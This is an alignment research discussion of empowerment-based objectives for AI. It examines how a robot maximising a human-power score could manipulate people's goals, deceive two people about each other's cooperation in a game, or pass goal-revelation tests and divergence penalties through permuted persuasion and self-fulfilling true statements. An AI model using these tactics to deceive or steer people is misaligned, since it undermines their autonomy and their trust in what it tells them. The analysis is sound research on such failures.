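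Byrnes argues that in practice people distinguish manipulation from other influence by whether they approve of it, which is why a bestseller is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People* rather than *How to Win Friends and Manipulate People*. An AI trying to achieve some outcome without manipulating anyone could gradually shift social norms towards it and classify each step as helpful advice.

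The worry about manipulation does not depend on the free-will diagnosis. One commenter defined deception without referring to free will. On this definition, A deceives H when A tells H something false and H believes it and acts on it in a way that suits A. This covers the case of Bob and the button. Manipulation through true statements is harder to cover, because an AI that knows a person well can influence them by choosing which facts to mention and in what order, even if every belief the person forms is correct.

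In 2024 Max Harms, who also works on corrigibility, suggested a stopgap that penalises the AI for any difference between the person's values after it acts and what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms admitted that this discourages even a chat about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, because learning plain facts also changes what people want.

In the comments, Harms replied that the penalty concerns only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI may change someone's plan to visit a shop by telling them it is closed, but the penalty should prevent it from changing how much they care about pigs by telling them harrowing stories about the animals. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated his objection, but he still couldn't use the idea because he has no way to install such an abstract distinction in the brain-like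 AI he studies.

Harms's distinction avoids penalising ordinary information, but the baseline creates another problem. Suppose a cult is recruiting someone who, without the AI, would come to share its values. An AI that shows them evidence of the cult's abuses is penalised for moving their values away from that baseline.

Byrnes also criticised Cannell for passing over the problem. Cannell replied that the passage dealt with the mathematical definition of empowerment, not with manipulation. He agreed that any approach to alignment is complicated by the fact that human desires can change, and wrote that an AI that maximises people's power might find manipulating them the best way to raise their long-term potential. He compared this to the trade-offs parents face with children. His original essay had already called influencing people with clever words "fairly low hanging fruit" for such an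 AI, and predicted that it would eventually want to change some aspects of their minds, though he trusted that these changes would be in their long-term interest.

One reply to Byrnes argued that a good definition of manipulation must exist. Any general intelligence has to split problems into parts, and it would work badly if the process solving one part kept overwriting the aims of the others. The reply concluded that capable minds must already contain some form of non-manipulation. Byrnes answered that people simply keep the main goal at the back of their minds while working on a part of it. The respondent countered that people often lose sight of the main goal. Even if the argument is right, we still don't know what the definition is.

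A more practical idea is an AI that informs people without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes rejects it because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, and beliefs are connected to desires. A commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully, but not for them to reach any particular conclusion. This looks like the most promising of the proposals, because testing whether a listener can restate an argument doesn't require rewarding the AI when the listener agrees with it. The AI would still choose which arguments to explain.

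### What the score registers when a goal changes

Suppose all four rooms off the hall are open and the person wants to go to the library. The robot talks them into preferring the study. Heitzig and Potham count every possible goal equally, so the person has 2 bits of power both before and after the conversation.

This indifference protects people from one kind of manipulation. An assistant that scores itself on satisfied wishes could leave the library locked and persuade the person to want the study instead, a danger Mitelut et al. describe. A robot that counts attainable goals can't raise its score this way and still has to unlock the door. But changing someone's mind doesn't lower its score either, so it will persuade one person if that saves a step it can use to open a door for another.

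The equations barely allow the robot to represent such persuasion. In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that a person's goals may change at any time, and it averages over independent draws in which every goal is equally likely. Nothing the robot does in this model can make one goal more likely than another. It can still affect how people pursue a given goal, since their habits and error rates may vary from state to state.

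So the same change in behaviour can get two different scores. Suppose the person stops going to the library after a talk with the robot. If they would still walk there whenever they wanted to, C for the library stays at 1. If the robot has made them so afraid of the library that they would stay away even when they wanted a book, C for the library falls, just as if the robot had locked the door. The score therefore falls when manipulation stops people from acting on a goal, but not when it replaces the goal. An observer who sees only the change in behaviour can't easily tell which has happened, and how it is counted depends on the robot's own model.

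Heitzig and Potham's compromise of learning which goals are likely removes the protection against manipulation, because the score then uses a weighted average over goals instead of a plain sum. Suppose the two far rooms are locked and the four rooms start with equal weights. The weighted average is 0.5, or −1 bit. Unlocking the door raises it to 1, or 0 bits. If the robot instead leaves the door locked and persuades the person to prefer the near rooms, until the far ones have a combined weight of 5%, the average rises to 0.95, or −0.07 bits, so the score in bits gains 93% as much as it would from unlocking the door.

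A designer could stop this by fixing the weights before the robot speaks. But the robot would then also ignore changes of mind that people make for good reasons, unless somebody told it which changes to accept, and that brings back Byrnes's problem.

One reply to Byrnes proposed that an AI is manipulating people if they all end up wanting the same thing, such as pink ponies, whoever they were to begin with, and giving counsel if what they end up wanting depends on who they were. *Goal revelation*, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define as the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events that follows, could measure this dependence. They assume that the goal stays fixed during the period they measure, but one can apply the same formula to the person's initial goal.

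If people start out wanting each of the four rooms equally often and go where they want, revelation is 2 bits. If the robot talks everyone into going to the study, revelation falls to 0 and the test detects the manipulation. But if the robot persuades everyone who wants the kitchen to go to the study, everyone who wants the study to go to the library, and so on around the four rooms, revelation stays at 2 bits, as with the secretly rewired interface. The robot then passes the test although nobody goes where they originally wanted. Checking how often people attain their original goals would catch this, but it would also count every sincere change of mind as a failure.

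### Two people who expect the worst

A power score can also reward a robot for deceiving people about each other. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe two fully rational people who each have one goal and can either cooperate or defect. If the other person defects, cooperating gives a person a 1/3 chance of reaching their goal and defecting gives 1/6. If the other person cooperates, cooperating gives 3/4 and defecting gives 1. Each person therefore does best by doing the opposite of what they expect from the other, and the robot chooses what they expect.

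| What the robot makes them expect | What they do | Chances of reaching their goals | Sum inside the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expects the other to defect | Both cooperate | 3/4 and 3/4 | 3.6 |
| One expects defection, the other cooperation | The first cooperates, the second defects | 1/3 and 1 | 10 |
| Each expects the other to cooperate | Both defect | 1/6 and 1/6 | 72 |

The last column uses ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, and a smaller sum means more aggregate power. Only the middle row, which covers two cases because the people's roles can be swapped, involves correct beliefs. A hard optimiser makes both people wrongly expect defection. A soft one with β_r = 5 and η = 1 is about 176 times as likely to do this as to choose either honest option, so it deceives them about 99% of the time.

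Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest that the better result might justify the deception, but leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable. On average, people have a 75% chance of reaching their goals instead of 67%. But each person expects the other to defect and then sees them cooperate. Anyone who notices the mismatch will be slower to believe the robot next time, and its promises about what its buttons do are useful only if people believe them.

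The robot could do almost as well honestly if the game allowed it to announce that it will pick a plan at random and tell each person only their own part. The plan would be for both to cooperate with probability 1/4, and for only one to defect with probability 3/8 for each person. A person told to defect knows that the other will cooperate, so they are happy to comply. A person told to cooperate faces a 60% chance that the other will defect, which makes both choices equally good for them. If both comply, each reaches their goal 69% of the time, and nobody believes anything false. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. The sum is 4.2 when scored at the announcement, so a soft robot with this option would still prefer the lie, but only by about 2.4 to 1.

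Heitzig and Potham propose discouraging such lies with a penalty on the robot's reward. The penalty would grow with the Shannon divergence between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot predicts. It should also encourage the robot to share its predictions, which would help people coordinate.

How well this works depends on how divergence is measured and how heavily it is penalised. One natural measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of people's beliefs from the truth. It is infinite when someone is certain of something false, so any penalty would stop the lie as Heitzig and Potham describe it. But the robot doesn't need to make people certain. Each person cooperates once they think the other is more than 60% likely to defect, and that belief diverges from the truth by only about 1.3 bits per person. The lie lowers the sum from 10 to 3.6, so the penalty prevents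 it only if each bit of divergence reduces the robot's reward by more than about 2.4 units.

That penalty has to rise with the stakes. If the chances were 1/30 and 1/60 instead of 1/3 and 1/6, the robot would have to persuade each person that defection was about 94% likely, and the penalty would have to exceed about 112 per bit. A penalty set for everyday misunderstandings would be too small to deter the robot from lying in an emergency.

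The penalty also does not stop the robot from steering people with true statements. It can tell the first person that the second will defect, and the second that the first will cooperate. Both statements come true because the two people believe them, so each person's belief matches what the other does and there is no divergence to penalise. But the robot has decided who is certain to reach their goal and who has a one-in-three chance. The penalty would also not apply if the robot persuaded the first person to want something else, because it covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour.
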